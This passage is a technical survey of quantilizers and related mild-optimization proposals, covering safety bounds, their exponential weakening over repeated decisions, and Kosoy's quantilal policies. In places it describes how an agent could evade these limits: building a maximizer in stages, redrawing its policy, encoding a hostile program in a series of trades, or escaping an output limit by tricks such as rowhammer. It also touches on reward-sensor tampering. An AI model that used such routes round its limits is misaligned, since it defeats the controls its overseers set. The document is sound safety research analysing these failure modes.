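A coin toss shows why. Suppose the agent wants to maximize the lower of its expected scores under two utility functions. If the coin lands heads, it gets 10 under the first function and 0 under the second. If the coin lands tails, it can choose either that same result or the reverse. The best plan before the toss is to choose the reverse on tails, so that each function averages 5. But an agent that saw tails and ignored the heads case would pick between the two options with equal probability, to get an expected 5 under each. Averaged over both sides of the coin, the first function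 would then get 7.5 and the second only 2.5, which is half the worst-case score of the original plan.

Diffractor's update avoids this by crediting each utility function with what it would have received elsewhere. The post proves that, judged by the original goal from the start of time, following the updated goal does at least as well as switching to any other goal. Because the theorem allows ties, it shows that the agent never gains by rewriting its goal, but not that it would refuse every rewrite.

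Gillen doubted that this had much to do with reflective stability. He read the theorem as describing an incentive to keep the same goal whatever the agent observes, and asked whether an agent using causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by what they cause, couldn't also be stable. drocta replied that such an agent would want to change how it reasons if it expected to face versions of Newcomb's problem, in which someone predicts the agent's choice and fills boxes with money accordingly. Gillen conceded the point and said he had meant the narrower property of preserving a safeguard. The theorem is relevant to that property when the safeguard follows from the goal, because an agent that keeps its worst-case goal also keeps its reason to randomize.

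The agent also has to apply the goal to what its subagents do. Gillen thought an infrafunction could let an agent work out, case by case, that creating a particular optimizer would be bad. To do this, the infrafunction must treat subagents' actions much like the agent's own, or give cautious scores to states of the world unlike any the designers have seen. Otherwise, starting the optimizer's program looks like a single harmless action. If either condition held, he expected the agent to create other agents that randomize as it does, because the worst-case calculation was its reason for randomizing.

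Another commenter was uneasy about randomness being essential, and thought worst-case reasoning might bring back maximization. The commenter asked whether an agent could instead hold a probability distribution over possible utility functions and quantilize for the worst 10 per cent of them. Nobody in the thread answered.

### The assumption behind the bound

Gillen's main objection was that Diffractor's assumed limit on the average gap hid most of the difficulty of reflective stability. If the limit holds, even an ordinary quantilizer rarely builds a harmful optimizer, so the new kind of goal is not needed to prevent this. If the limit fails, a worst-case agent plans against the wrong set of utility functions. Suppose γ builds a maximizer with probability 0.3, and the agent treats this as one action under a limit of k = 1. The largest penalty it can consider is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. But if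 the maximizer does 1,000 units of hidden harm, the true average gap is at least 300.

drocta tried a reply on Diffractor's behalf. A quantilizer acts as if it believed the limit, whether or not anyone has proved it, so perhaps any quantilizer should be reflectively stable. drocta then saw the problem with this. A γ that always modified the agent into something else would produce a quantilizer that did the same. Gillen agreed that simply assuming the limit seemed wrong. An agent's confidence in U can make its choices coherent, but it can't make a bad γ safe.

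Gillen and drocta had different base distributions in mind. drocta meant the behaviour of an agent already known to be acceptably safe, such as a person working in a particular context. Gillen wanted a base distribution γ that covered a much wider range of behaviour, because permitting only familiar actions would restrict the agent's abilities too much. He also asked how anyone could know that the supposedly safe agent was safe, since estimating its average results would require running it many times, and those runs would include its most dangerous behaviour.

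Gillen's wide distributions have their own problem. He argued that simple priors over policies don't clearly separate the policies that create optimizers from the rest, so there is always a region at the top of the ranking where "create an optimizer" makes up most of the probability. For example, suppose a prior halves a program's probability for every extra bit of length. If a program that searches for high U takes 200 bits, and one that spells out an equally good plan step by step takes 300, the search program is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable. Unless there are astronomically many good step-by-step plans, search programs will dominate the top of the ranking. Lowering q then makes the quantilizer more likely to draw a search program from γ, which is the outcome its designers should fear.

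### How often people delegate

A γ based on human behaviour can still include building a maximizer, because people often delegate. A programmer who has to schedule a week of deliveries may well write a program that searches for the cheapest route. *Mild optimization* argues that a sufficiently advanced human intelligence will at some stage get lazy and start building a general AI to do the work, because that is easier and takes only a limited amount of effort. The page offers this as a warning about defining mildness by effort, but it also applies to defining γ by what a person would do.

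The overall rate of delegation can overstate the danger, because most of the optimizing programs people write are weak or confined to a narrow problem. Suppose optimizing programs have a probability of 5 per cent under γ, and one in 10,000 of them is powerful enough to be dangerous. If all optimizing programs rank above direct work, a 0.01-quantilizer will always delegate, since these programs more than fill its top 1 per cent. The dangerous ones have a probability of only 5 in a million under γ. If they rank at the very top, the agent builds one with a probability of 1 in 2,000.

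Designers would therefore need to know the base rate of dangerous delegation in particular, and measuring the rate of a rare event takes many samples. If a reviewer read N independent draws from γ and found no dangerous delegation, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true rate would be about 3/N. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million such draws. Reading proposals is safer than carrying them out, which answers part of Gillen's worry, but reviewers would have to recognize a dangerous program from its text. The rate could also differ between settings, since a person with powerful AI tools may delegate far more readily than a person without them.

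drocta acknowledged a further obstacle, that nobody has access to the true distribution of human behaviour in a given context and designers would have to train an approximation. If the approximation overstates how often people start dangerous optimizers, the limit of ε/q rises by the same factor.

Gillen's best guess at a workaround was to draw simple, conservative boundaries around familiar policies and states of the world. When a plan crossed a boundary, the agent would assume that the true utility might be much lower than U. Because the boundaries were simple, designers could teach them from relatively few, mostly ordinary examples, or perhaps from abstract descriptions. An infrafunction could store many such boundaries and limit optimization more tightly in some regions than in others. He thought this was much neater than building the same information into γ.

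He thought one disadvantage was unavoidable. To guard against what its subagents might do, the agent must care about the consequences of actions other than its own, and this concern easily extends to people's actions. An agent that scores whole histories of the world by their worst case then has an incentive to stop people from taking the world into unfamiliar states. In Gillen's view, an agent that scores only its own policies lacks this incentive, to the extent that stopping people does not itself cross a boundary. But it also loses the advantage of judging subagents as the need arises, because its designers must work out the consequences of most policies in advance to prove the bound.

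## How the safety bound weakens over many decisions

A quantilizer's guarantee, an expected hidden cost of at most k/q, covers a single draw from γ. A working agent makes many decisions, and the early ones change what the later ones can do. The obvious approach is per-step quantilization, in which the agent quantilizes separately for each action. This is easier to set up than quantilizing over complete plans because it needs only a distribution over the next action. But according to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. She had earlier illustrated the difficulty with two very small games in September 2015.

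### Two games played separately or together

In each of Taylor's games the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The games don't affect each other, and γ is uniform over pairs of numbers. Suppose q is 1/8. An agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers of at least 0.875. An agent that quantilizes once, over pairs of numbers, draws from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5, so it might name 0.6 and 0.95.

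Pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875 make up 1/64 of all pairs. In the worst case, the entire hidden cost falls on those pairs. The agent that plays the games separately then always incurs it, so its expected cost is 64 times that of γ, while the agent that quantilizes over pairs has an expected cost only 8 times that of γ. Playing separately earns slightly more utility on average, 1.875 compared with about 1.67.

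Taylor then considered the case where the hidden cost is additive, meaning that each game has its own cost and the total is their sum. Quantilizing each game separately multiplies each game's expected cost by at most 8, so it multiplies the expected total by at most 8. On that assumption, quantilizing the games separately is acceptable.

She warned that assuming additive costs can be dangerous. Suppose a program buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and γ gives each option a probability of one half. Another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades spell out the source code of a hostile AI, the AI starts running. Each trade was at most twice as likely as under γ, so someone who assumed additive costs would conclude that the trader was at most twice as dangerous as random trading.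 But the whole sequence of trades can be up to 2^1,000,000 times as likely as under γ.

Taylor argued that a designer who assumed additive costs would have no objection to an agent that produced such a file. She didn't think independent quantilizing would produce one, because an agent that ranks each trade by that trade's profit has no reason to make the trades spell anything.

Harm can also come from a combination of actions that nobody planned. Suppose selling is slightly more profitable than buying for a thousand minutes in a row, and a thousand consecutive sales would crash the market. Random trading would almost never produce that many sales in a row, but a 0.5-quantilizer sells every time because selling is the better half of its options each minute.

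### Three bounds for n decisions

Suppose an agent makes n decisions with the same q, and let h be a complete history, made up of its actions and the world's responses to them. The probability of h is the product of the probabilities of all these events, each given what came before. The world responds to an action in the same way whether the agent or γ chose it, so the responses cancel when one divides the agent's probability for h by γ's. That leaves a product of n likelihood ratios, each at most 1/q:

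Q(h)/γ(h) ≤ 1/qⁿ

If the hidden cost may depend on the whole history in any way, and averages k over the histories that γ would produce, the same reasoning as for one decision gives

expected hidden cost ≤ k/qⁿ

With q = 0.1 and n = 10, the factor is ten billion.

The agent's likelihood ratio is nearly always at this ceiling. Every action above the cut-off has the maximum ratio of 1/q, so a history of n such actions is exactly 1/qⁿ times as likely as under γ. Whether this causes harm depends on how the hidden costs are distributed.

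A reply to Taylor's 2015 discussion suggested interpreting the ratio through a betting game. One system acts, and a second system bets, at fixed odds, that the action came from the AI and not from γ. At odds that are fair under γ, a winning bet that the action will be in the top tenth returns ten times the stake. This bet always wins against a 0.1-quantilizer, so a bettor who starts with one pound and restakes all the winnings has ten billion pounds after ten decisions. A person might plausibly take any one of these actions, but the ten together are overwhelming evidence that no person produced them.

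The bound is much better if each decision has a hidden cost of its own and γ is safe everywhere. Suppose that in every state the agent can reach, an action drawn from γ would have an expected hidden cost of at most k. The one-decision bound then applies in each state, however the agent got there, so each decision costs at most k/q on average and

expected total cost ≤ nk/q

An agent that followed γ could incur a total of nk, so the multiplier is still 1/q, as it was for one decision.

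Designers may know only that each step costs k on average along the histories γ would produce. By step t the agent has made t choices, and the history so far may be up to 1/qᵗ times as likely as under γ. The expected cost of that step is therefore at most k/qᵗ, and

expected total cost ≤ k/q + k/q² + … + k/qⁿ

For q = 0.5 and n = 10, this comes to 2,046k. An agent following the same rule would have a limit of 20k if γ were equally safe in every reachable state.

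The following table gives each limit as a multiple of γ's total cost, assuming that γ incurs a cost of exactly k at each step where costs are separate.

| q | Decisions | Separate costs, γ safe in every state | Separate costs, γ safe on its own histories | Any cost of the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 205 | 1,024 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1.1 billion | 10 billion |
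| 0.5 | 100 | 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

An agent can reach all of these limits. Suppose γ gives the top-ranked action a probability of exactly q at every step, so the quantilizer always takes it. If the cost falls on that action whenever it occurs, the agent reaches the limit for a γ that is safe in every state. If the cost falls only on unbroken runs of that action from the start, the agent reaches the much larger limits.

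Dividing the cost into steps doesn't help much by itself, because a cost that depends on the whole history can always be assigned to the final step. It then counts as a per-step cost, but designers still know it only along the histories that γ itself produces. The limit in that column is somewhat lower than the limit for the whole history because harm done early has been multiplied fewer times. To avoid exponential growth, the designers need γ to be safe in the states that the agent creates.

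### When the mild bound applies

A designer therefore has to ask whether the agent's earlier choices can create a situation in which ordinary behaviour is unusually dangerous. If a program translates unrelated documents, keeps no memory between them, and nothing else connects the translations, then the hundredth document is no more hazardous than the first and nk/q is a reasonable limit. In Taylor's trading example, the other computer's memory connected the trader's decisions, even though the trader had no need of a memory of its own.

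Suppose instead that the agent drives a car, γ is the behaviour of careful drivers, and U is progress along the road. Every second, the agent chooses from the fastest tenth of what a careful driver might do next. Each choice is a small, normal acceleration, but after a minute the car may be going faster than any careful driver has ever gone, and a turn of the wheel that was harmless at 50 kilometres an hour could now overturn it. A value of k measured on careful drivers' journeys is still correct for those journeys, but the designers can learn very little from it about this one.

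The pinball task in Carey's experiments has the same structure. Its hidden cost is a penalty for each time step the ball spends between two bumpers, where a player can keep it indefinitely by nudging the table. An ordinary move carries a much higher expected penalty if the ball is already between the bumpers. To use nk/q, the designers would have to set k for the worst state the agent could reach, and the bound might then be too high to be reassuring. Carey fits the task to the theory by treating a complete policy as one action and the total penalty over an episode as its cost.

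Designers will probably have evidence for only the weaker assumption. Records of people at work give the average cost along histories that people produce. Showing that γ is safe in every reachable state would require putting people into all the strange situations an agent might create, including ones nobody has thought of. If γ is a trained imitation of people, the model also has no examples from those situations, so it may predict poorly what a person would do there.

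It also matters whether mistakes are reversible. Carey mentions a 2017 analysis of quantilizing by Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and others. It covers ergodic decision problems, which are roughly those where the agent can always get from any state to any other. Many games and some industrial processes fit this condition, but it excludes permanent disasters. An agent that has started a powerful maximizer, for example, may be unable to return to its earlier state.

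Taylor's intuition was that quantilizing independent tasks separately is usually not dangerous. She asked whether some constraint on the agent could permit this while ruling out the trader that spells out a program. The constraint would have to be stricter than the one needed for additive costs, but looser than one that guards against every possible hidden cost. In work from April 2018, Vanessa Kosoy considered one possibility, a hidden penalty that depends on the current state.

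### What repetition does to the cap on delegation

If ε, the chance that γ builds a maximizer, is one in a million, the single-decision limit of ε/q is one in 10,000 for a 0.01-quantilizer. Suppose the agent is at that limit and makes 1,000 decisions. The chance that it builds at least one maximizer is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

After 10,000 decisions the chance is about 63 per cent. An agent acting once a second would make that many in less than three hours.

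A person making the same 1,000 decisions would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of building a maximizer, so the quantilizer is still roughly 1/q times as likely to do it. The total risk grows because the agent has more opportunities, and one success may be enough to do permanent harm. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over a million decisions, designers would need to keep the risk of each one below one in a hundred million. With q = 0.01, ε would have to be below one in ten billion. Confirming this at 95 per cent confidence would take about thirty billion draws from γ with no dangerous delegation.

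The problem is worse when the agent can build the maximizer in stages. Suppose the job takes ten steps, and each has probability 0.1 under γ given the earlier ones. The steps might be writing a search routine, collecting data or renting a server, all ordinary for a programmer. The probability of completing all ten under γ is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if each step ranks highest under U when its turn comes, it exactly fills the top tenth of γ, so a per-step 0.1-quantilizer always takes it and completes the maximizer with certainty.

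A quantilizer is much less likely to complete the route to a maximizer when the steps are less common under γ. If each of the ten steps has a conditional probability of 0.05, the quantilizer takes each one half the time and completes all ten about once in 1,000 tries, provided each step still ranks first. At 0.01, it takes each step one time in ten and completes all ten once in ten billion tries. The danger is therefore greatest when every step on the route is something people often do.

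### Why the first step would rank highest

A half-built maximizer may be useless, so whether the first step toward building one ranks highest depends on what the agent expects itself to do afterwards. Suppose the agent has only one chance to begin. Ordinary work is worth 92, a finished maximizer 99, and taking the first step and then giving up 91.9.

If the agent assumes that γ will make all its later decisions, it expects a one-in-a-billion chance of completing the other nine steps. The first step is then worth almost exactly 91.9 and ranks below ordinary work.

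The example assumes that the agent correctly expects to keep quantilizing and judges each action by where its later choices will lead, so it can reason backwards from the end. At the tenth step, finishing the maximizer is worth 99 and giving up is worth less, so finishing ranks first and the agent will certainly do it. At the ninth step the agent can predict this, so continuing is also worth 99. The same reasoning applies back to the first step, where starting the maximizer is worth 99 and ordinary work is worth 92.

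Designers could instead tell the agent to rank actions as though all later actions would be drawn from γ. The agent would then have no reason to begin a long project that is useful only once finished, whether that project is building a maximizer or something the designers want. This protection is incomplete, because some steps toward a maximizer, such as writing a search routine or renting a server, may also help with the ordinary work and can rank highly for that reason alone. An agent that has already taken nine such steps can also see the benefit of the tenth without much foresight.

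drocta described the forecasting version in the 2023 discussion of infrafunctions, and wondered whether it would behave like an agent with a worst-case goal for the whole episode. drocta found the question difficult and left it there. Taylor's two games show that the two can differ. The worst-case agent prefers whichever pairs have the highest total, so it ranks 0.8 and 1.0 above 0.88 and 0.88. The agent that quantilizes each game separately may choose the second pair but never the first.

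One rare step can protect against the whole sequence. Suppose nine of the ten steps are common but the last has a probability of one in a million under γ, perhaps because it requires a password that people hardly ever use. A 0.1-quantilizer would take that step with a probability of at most one in 100,000. An agent that foresees this will expect little benefit from the other nine, so the first step no longer ranks highest. Designers can rely on this protection only as far as they are confident that no series of common steps can replace the rare one.

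The bound also depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose a forty-character command starts a powerful optimizer, and γ assigns each character a probability of 0.1 given the characters before it. If the agent quantilizes over complete commands with q = 0.1, it types this one with probability at most 10⁻³⁹. If it quantilizes character by character with the same γ and q, and each character of the command ranks first, it types the command every time.

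### Counting choices in bits

Likelihood ratios multiply over decisions, so it is often easier to work with their logarithms, which add. A q-quantilizer's ratio of 1/q corresponds to log₂(1/q) bits, which is 1 bit for q = 0.5 and about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1. Over one hundred decisions at q = 0.1, the total can reach about 332 bits.

These bits also measure how much the agent can choose. In a November 2021 LessWrong post, the contributor itaibn0 argued that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer that must specify its strategy in n bits. On this view, the two achieve about the same for any goal, allowing either one a number of extra bits that does not depend on n.

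At most 2ⁿ⁺¹ strategies can be written in n bits or fewer, so the best strategy that an optimizer can write in n bits makes up at least 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ of them. If the base distribution γ gives these short strategies a fixed share of its total probability, the best one has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ under γ, reduced by a constant factor. A quantilizer whose top fraction is no larger than that probability will pick this strategy or one at least as good.

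For the other half, suppose a fixed pseudo-random generator produces a long list of strategies that resemble draws from γ. About one strategy in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so the first of these almost certainly appears within a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries. An optimizer can specify its position in the list with about n bits, plus a constant number of bits for the generator and the instruction to carry out the strategy at that position. The optimizer can therefore do at least as well as that strategy, which is the kind the quantilizer would have drawn.

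itaibn0 concluded that quantilizing is a failure, because MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and was not satisfied with that approach. The commenters mostly questioned what the argument assumed about γ. One of them imagined a humanoid robot that is supposed to make coffee. If γ consists of random motor signals, nearly every draw leaves the robot twitching on the floor, and q has to be astronomically small before the agent does anything useful. But suppose γ imitates people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time. The best quarter of their attempts will be better than their average, so a 0.25-quantilizer already improves on them.

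The same commenter accepted a version of the equivalence in which this robot behaves like an imitator of people combined with a superintelligent AI that can output only 2 bits, which the imitator uses as its random seed. The AI can pick one of four human-like attempts, much as best-of-4 sampling does. This version avoids the constant number of extra bits, which could easily be larger than the 2 or 3 bits of a typical single decision.

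Another commenter agreed that a quantilizer is safe or capable only relative to γ, and asked whether itaibn0 had assumed a uniform distribution. itaibn0 replied that the argument requires only that about one in 2ⁿ random strategies carries out any given n-bit strategy. For example, random movements might cancel out around a few purposeful ones, or a strategy might begin by typing a program into another computer and then switch itself off, making the rest of it irrelevant. This assumption is plausible for a very wide γ, but much less plausible for a γ confined to what people do with a joystick, where many short programs have no counterpart.

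The joystick commenter also noted that two systems with equivalent outputs can work differently inside, and that one might be more likely than the other to use a trick such as rowhammer, which alters data in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. A limit of 2 bits applies only to the official output. A superintelligent AI searching for the best 2 bits might look for a way around the limit, while a simple program that draws attempts and sorts them probably would not.

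These objections weaken the conclusion that quantilizing fails, at least for a single decision. Two bits that choose among four ordinary attempts at making coffee are less worrying than two bits from an AI that decides what the bits mean. The cost bound also still holds after the translation. If every n-bit strategy has a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ under γ, up to the constant factor, then an optimizer that always picks one of these strategies has a likelihood ratio of at most about 2ⁿ.

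The equivalence is more troubling over many decisions, because the agent's total number of bits grows in proportion to the number of decisions, whatever γ is. At 8 bits per character, 332 bits could encode about 41 characters, enough for a short command. Taylor's trader has one bit a minute and needs a million bits to write its program. The bits are dangerous only if something can store and combine them. A translator that chooses among ten versions of each document also has 3.3 bits per document. It can use those bits only to improve individual translations if different people read the documents and never compare them, but the bits may add up to a message if a single computer collects every document.

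### The price of a fixed total

Designers who can't rule out accumulation could limit the likelihood ratio for the whole history instead. To keep that ratio at 10 over 100 decisions, a per-step quantilizer needs q¹⁰⁰ = 0.1, or q ≈ 0.977, so it would discard only the worst 2.3 per cent of γ at each decision. In the earlier example with a thousand equally likely actions, worth from 1 to 1,000, its expected utility per decision would be about 512, compared with 500.5 for following γ and 950.5 for a single 0.1-quantilized choice.

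An agent could also follow γ for 99 decisions and use q = 0.1 for one important decision, which gives the same total ratio. This works well if the designers know in advance which decision matters. If success depends on making all hundred decisions unusually well, neither arrangement gets far beyond ordinary human performance.

One commenter on quantilizing thought that giving up the guarantee might be useful. The commenter argued that a quantilizer may be fine for stacking blocks, but curing cancer requires an AI to do something unlikely, and designers can't ask for that while restricting it to likely behaviour. A chain of a hundred actions, each at the ninety-ninth percentile of what people do, soon leads to situations people have not reached, and the commenter suggested that the moderation of each action might still bring some benefit that nobody yet understands. This may be true, but the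 cost bound doesn't support it, because with q = 0.01 at each of a hundred decisions, the upper limit on the likelihood ratio is 10²⁰⁰.

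## Choosing a whole policy at once instead of one action at a time

The proof of the cost bound applies to anything the agent can select with a single draw, including a complete policy, which specifies what the agent will do after every possible course of events. In whole-policy quantilization, γ is a distribution over policies. The agent ranks policies by expected total utility, draws one from the top fraction q, and follows it for the entire run. No policy becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, so the expected hidden cost of the entire run is at most k/q, where k is the expected hidden cost of the same run with a policy drawn directly from γ.

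When a quantilizer draws a whole policy at once, the factor stays at 1/q however long the run lasts, whereas per-step quantilization can raise it to 1/qⁿ over n steps. The bound also covers harm from combinations of actions, such as a long series of trades that encodes a program. If building a maximizer takes ten stages, and each stage has a probability of 0.1 under γ and ranks first, a per-step 0.1-quantilizer is certain to complete it. A 0.1-quantilizer that draws whole policies completes it with a probability of at most one in a billion.

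The base level k grows with the length of the run. If γ causes one unit of harm per step, k is 100 for a run of 100 steps, and the bound for a 0.01-quantilizer is 10,000. The agent can still react to events, because a policy can include instructions such as stopping work if someone objects.

### What a run of 100 steps earns

The agent gives up a good deal of utility for this protection. Suppose a run has 100 steps, and the utility of an action drawn from γ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, independently at each step. The agent knows each action's utility, and the utility of the run is the sum over its steps.

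| Rule | Expected total utility | Largest likelihood ratio for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Follow γ throughout | 50 | 1 |
| q = 0.01 at one step, γ at the other 99 | 50.5 | 100 |
| q ≈ 0.955 at every step | 52.25 | 100 |
| One draw from the top 1% of whole runs | 57.7 | 100 |
| q = 0.01 at every step | 99.5 | 10²⁰⁰ |

Under γ, the total has a standard deviation of √(100/12), or about 2.89. The top 1 per cent of a bell curve averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the best 1 per cent of runs average about 7.7 above the mean of 50. To spread the same factor of 100 evenly over the steps, the agent needs q¹⁰⁰ = 0.01. It then discards only the worst 4.5 per cent of actions at each step, raising the average utility of a step from 0.5 to 0.5225.

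The whole-run draw earns more under the same cap because it can accept a poor action in a run that is otherwise excellent. The per-step rule always discards that action but accepts any number of mediocre ones. In the top 1 per cent of runs, an action worth nearly 1 is only about 1.5 times as likely as under γ, and an action worth nearly 0 is about 0.6 times as likely. Seeing one step would therefore give an observer little reason to think the agent had optimized anything.

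In longer runs, the whole-run draw's gain over γ is larger in total but smaller as a percentage. Over 10,000 steps it gains about 77, while the even split still gains only about 2.3. But γ earns 5,000 over those steps, so the whole-run draw's gain falls from 15 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Lowering q doesn't help much either. For the 100-step runs to average 75, q would have to be smaller than one in a billion billion, and an agent that samples from γ would have to generate and evaluate more than a billion billion policies to find one that good.

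These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. If γ describes people, some of them are probably better than others at the whole job. In the extreme case, a policy's utility is the same at every step, and totals under γ are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The top 1 per cent then averages 99.5 with a likelihood ratio of 100, which matches the utility the agent gets by quantilizing every step. Whole-policy quantilization can therefore reach high utility with a small likelihood ratio when γ contains policies that are good throughout, but it needs a much larger ratio when a high total depends on getting lucky independently at each of a hundred steps.

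### Keeping to the first draw

The bound assumes that the agent doesn't choose again. Suppose it draws a policy from the top 1 per cent, follows it for 50 steps, and then quantilizes again over the remaining 50. The first half averages about 28.8 and the new second half about 30.4, so the expected total rises from 57.7 to about 59.3. The largest likelihood ratio rises from 100 to 10,000, because each of the two draws can multiply probabilities by up to 100. An agent that redrew the rest of its policy every ten steps would average about 62, and the proof would only limit its likelihood ratio to at most 10²⁰.

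To an agent that evaluates its options by U, each new draw looks like an improvement, so the agent has a reason to draw again, much as it has a reason to lower q when it can edit its own settings.

The agent can reconsider safely partway through a run if it takes into account the value it has already obtained. In the example, a run belongs to the top 1 per cent if its total is above about 56.7. After a first half worth 30, the second half has to exceed 26.7, and about 20 per cent of second halves do under γ. After a first half worth 25, it has to exceed 31.7, and only about one in 2,000 does. An agent that draws from exactly those continuations reproduces the original distribution over runs, so its likelihood ratio never exceeds 100. It has to select less strictly after a good first half than after an ordinary one, whereas a fresh 0.01-quantilizer takes the top 1 per cent of second halves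 in both cases.

Decision theorists call preferences dynamically consistent when the plan an agent prefers at the outset is still the one it prefers later. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has the same difficulty with a different rule, which judges a policy by a quantile of its outcomes, such as the median. It warns that if preferences are not dynamically consistent, a sequence of separate decisions may lead to a dominated result, meaning one worse than another the agent could have had. A quantilizer that redraws gains utility, so it isn't dominated in this sense, but it loses the limit on harm that its designers set at the start.

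A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a LessWrong post about Kosoy's research, thought quantilizing was safe when it produces a slightly "lucky" imitation of a person, but that pushing too hard would produce an unaligned intelligence that picks human-like behaviours to serve its own purposes. If the agent iterates quantilization steps, even a mild push might be too hard.

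### Limiting how often the agent visits each state

Drawing a whole policy protects against every pattern of hidden harm, but the agent gives up some performance for that protection even when most of the patterns are far-fetched. In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy studied a narrower case with a finite Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of repeated decisions. At each step the agent is in one of a fixed number of states and chooses an action. The state determines the agent's reward, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state.

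A reference policy σ replaces γ. Each state has a reward and a nonnegative penalty. The designers don't know the penalties, only that they average at most 1 over the states σ visits. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes average reward minus η times average penalty when an adversary chooses the penalties within this limit. The weight η converts penalties into units of reward. Kosoy calls the resulting policy a quantilal policy.

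The adversary does best to put the whole penalty on the state that the agent visits most disproportionately. A policy's guaranteed score is therefore

average reward − η × (largest ratio of the agent's visits to σ's visits)

where the ratio compares the share of time that each policy spends in a state, with later visits counting for less if the designers discount the future. This has the same form as the score for an agent with a worst-case goal. But the ratio now compares shares of time, so it doesn't multiply from one step to the next as the likelihood ratio of a history does.

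Suppose σ spends 90 per cent of its time in state A, 9 per cent in B and 1 per cent in C. The rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and η is 0.01. A policy that always stayed in C would be there 100 times as often as σ, so its score would be 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0. A policy that spent 90 per cent of its time in B and 10 per cent in C would visit each ten times as often as σ. It would earn 0.82 and score 0.82 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.72, which is the best possible score if the agent can divide its time freely. This policy is an ordinary quantilizer over states with q = 0.1. Usually the agent has less freedom. For example, it may have to pass through A to reach C, and then the best policy need not correspond to any top fraction of states.

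Kosoy proved that there is always a quantilal policy that is Markov, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state and the number of steps so far. If the discount is geometric, so that each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the policy can also be stationary, meaning that its choice doesn't depend on the step number either. The same results hold for ordinary optimal policies, but those can also be deterministic, while a quantilal policy may have to randomize.

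A quantilal policy is also practical to compute, at least for a small model. Kosoy first showed that an algorithm can approximate one to any accuracy in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, then gave an exact method that uses a linear program. Its unknowns are the guaranteed score and the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. The shares must add up to 1, agree with the transition probabilities, and be zero wherever σ never goes. For every state that σ visits, the guaranteed score can be at most the average reward minus η times the visit ratio there. Once a solver has found the highest guaranteed score, the agent's probability of taking an action in a state is that action's share of the time spent there.

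This solves much of the problem of repeated decisions. In Kosoy's approach, designers need to know only the average penalty along σ's own histories. With per-step quantilizing, knowing only that would leave them with a bound that grows exponentially. Her agent avoids this growth because it loses score for spending time in states that σ rarely visits. In the earlier driving example, σ never goes faster than a careful driver would, so if the car's speed is part of the state, a quantilal policy can't either.

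The protection works only if the penalty is a function of the current state. In Taylor's trading example, the harm depends on the order of a million trades. Including every trade so far in the state would make the number of states double with each trade, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states would be too slow to use. The analysis also assumes that the designers know the transition probabilities and that the agent always knows which state it is in. Kosoy listed unknown and partly hidden environments as future work. She hoped the method could also handle traps, which are states with no way back, if the reference policy has only a small probability of entering one.

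An agent with a stationary policy doesn't have to remember a draw, but it still has to commit to the policy, because the worst-case penalty depends on where the run begins. If the agent solved the problem again partway through, with its current state as the start, it would be assuming a new adversary with a new allowance.

Kosoy planned to combine this work with delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand decisions to a human advisor. The advisor would supply the reference policy, and the agent would learn it while operating. According to the commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy pointed out that a version based on timelines avoids the problem with repeated steps because a person acts as the oracle and estimates expected utility. Presumably this helps because the agent no longer ranks an action by what it could achieve through its own later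 optimization. Safety then depends on the person giving well-calibrated estimates of how likely a course of action is to succeed.

### An earlier proposal to quantilize over states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already applied the random draw to states instead of actions. It studies agents whose observed reward is sometimes wrong, such as a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. If any state's reward might be wrong in any way, no agent can do much better than the worst one, because the observations fit any set of true rewards and its exact opposite equally well. The paper therefore assumes that at most m of the N states are corrupt.

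It also assumes an easy environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state it likes. Good states are also common, in that for every threshold δ between 0 and 1, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a true reward of at least δ. The quantilizing agent wanders until it has seen every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

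At least (1 − δ)N states pass the threshold and at most m of them are corrupt, so the agent settles in a corrupt one with probability at most m/((1 − δ)N). Otherwise it earns at least δ at every step. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which gives

long-run regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(m/N))²

Regret here means the shortfall in true reward compared with an agent that knew which states were corrupt. If 0.1 per cent of the states are corrupt, the quantilizing agent's regret is at most about 0.06, while conventional reinforcement learners can have regret close to 1 under the same assumptions. The length of the run doesn't matter, because a single draw determines where the agent spends its time.

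Counting states also helps when many actions lead to the same corrupt state. Suppose one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. An agent that adds randomness to its actions will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, because most actions lead there. An agent that picks at random between the two states will end up in each half the time.

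Everitt and colleagues raise the same objection to drawing from the highest-scoring policies. If a corrupt state is easy to reach and to leave, many policies will pass through it and collect its false reward, so a draw from the top policies only selects among different routes to that state. The cost bound still holds, but a γ that spreads its probability over all those policies already has a high hidden cost k, so the bound of k/q is too loose to guarantee much.

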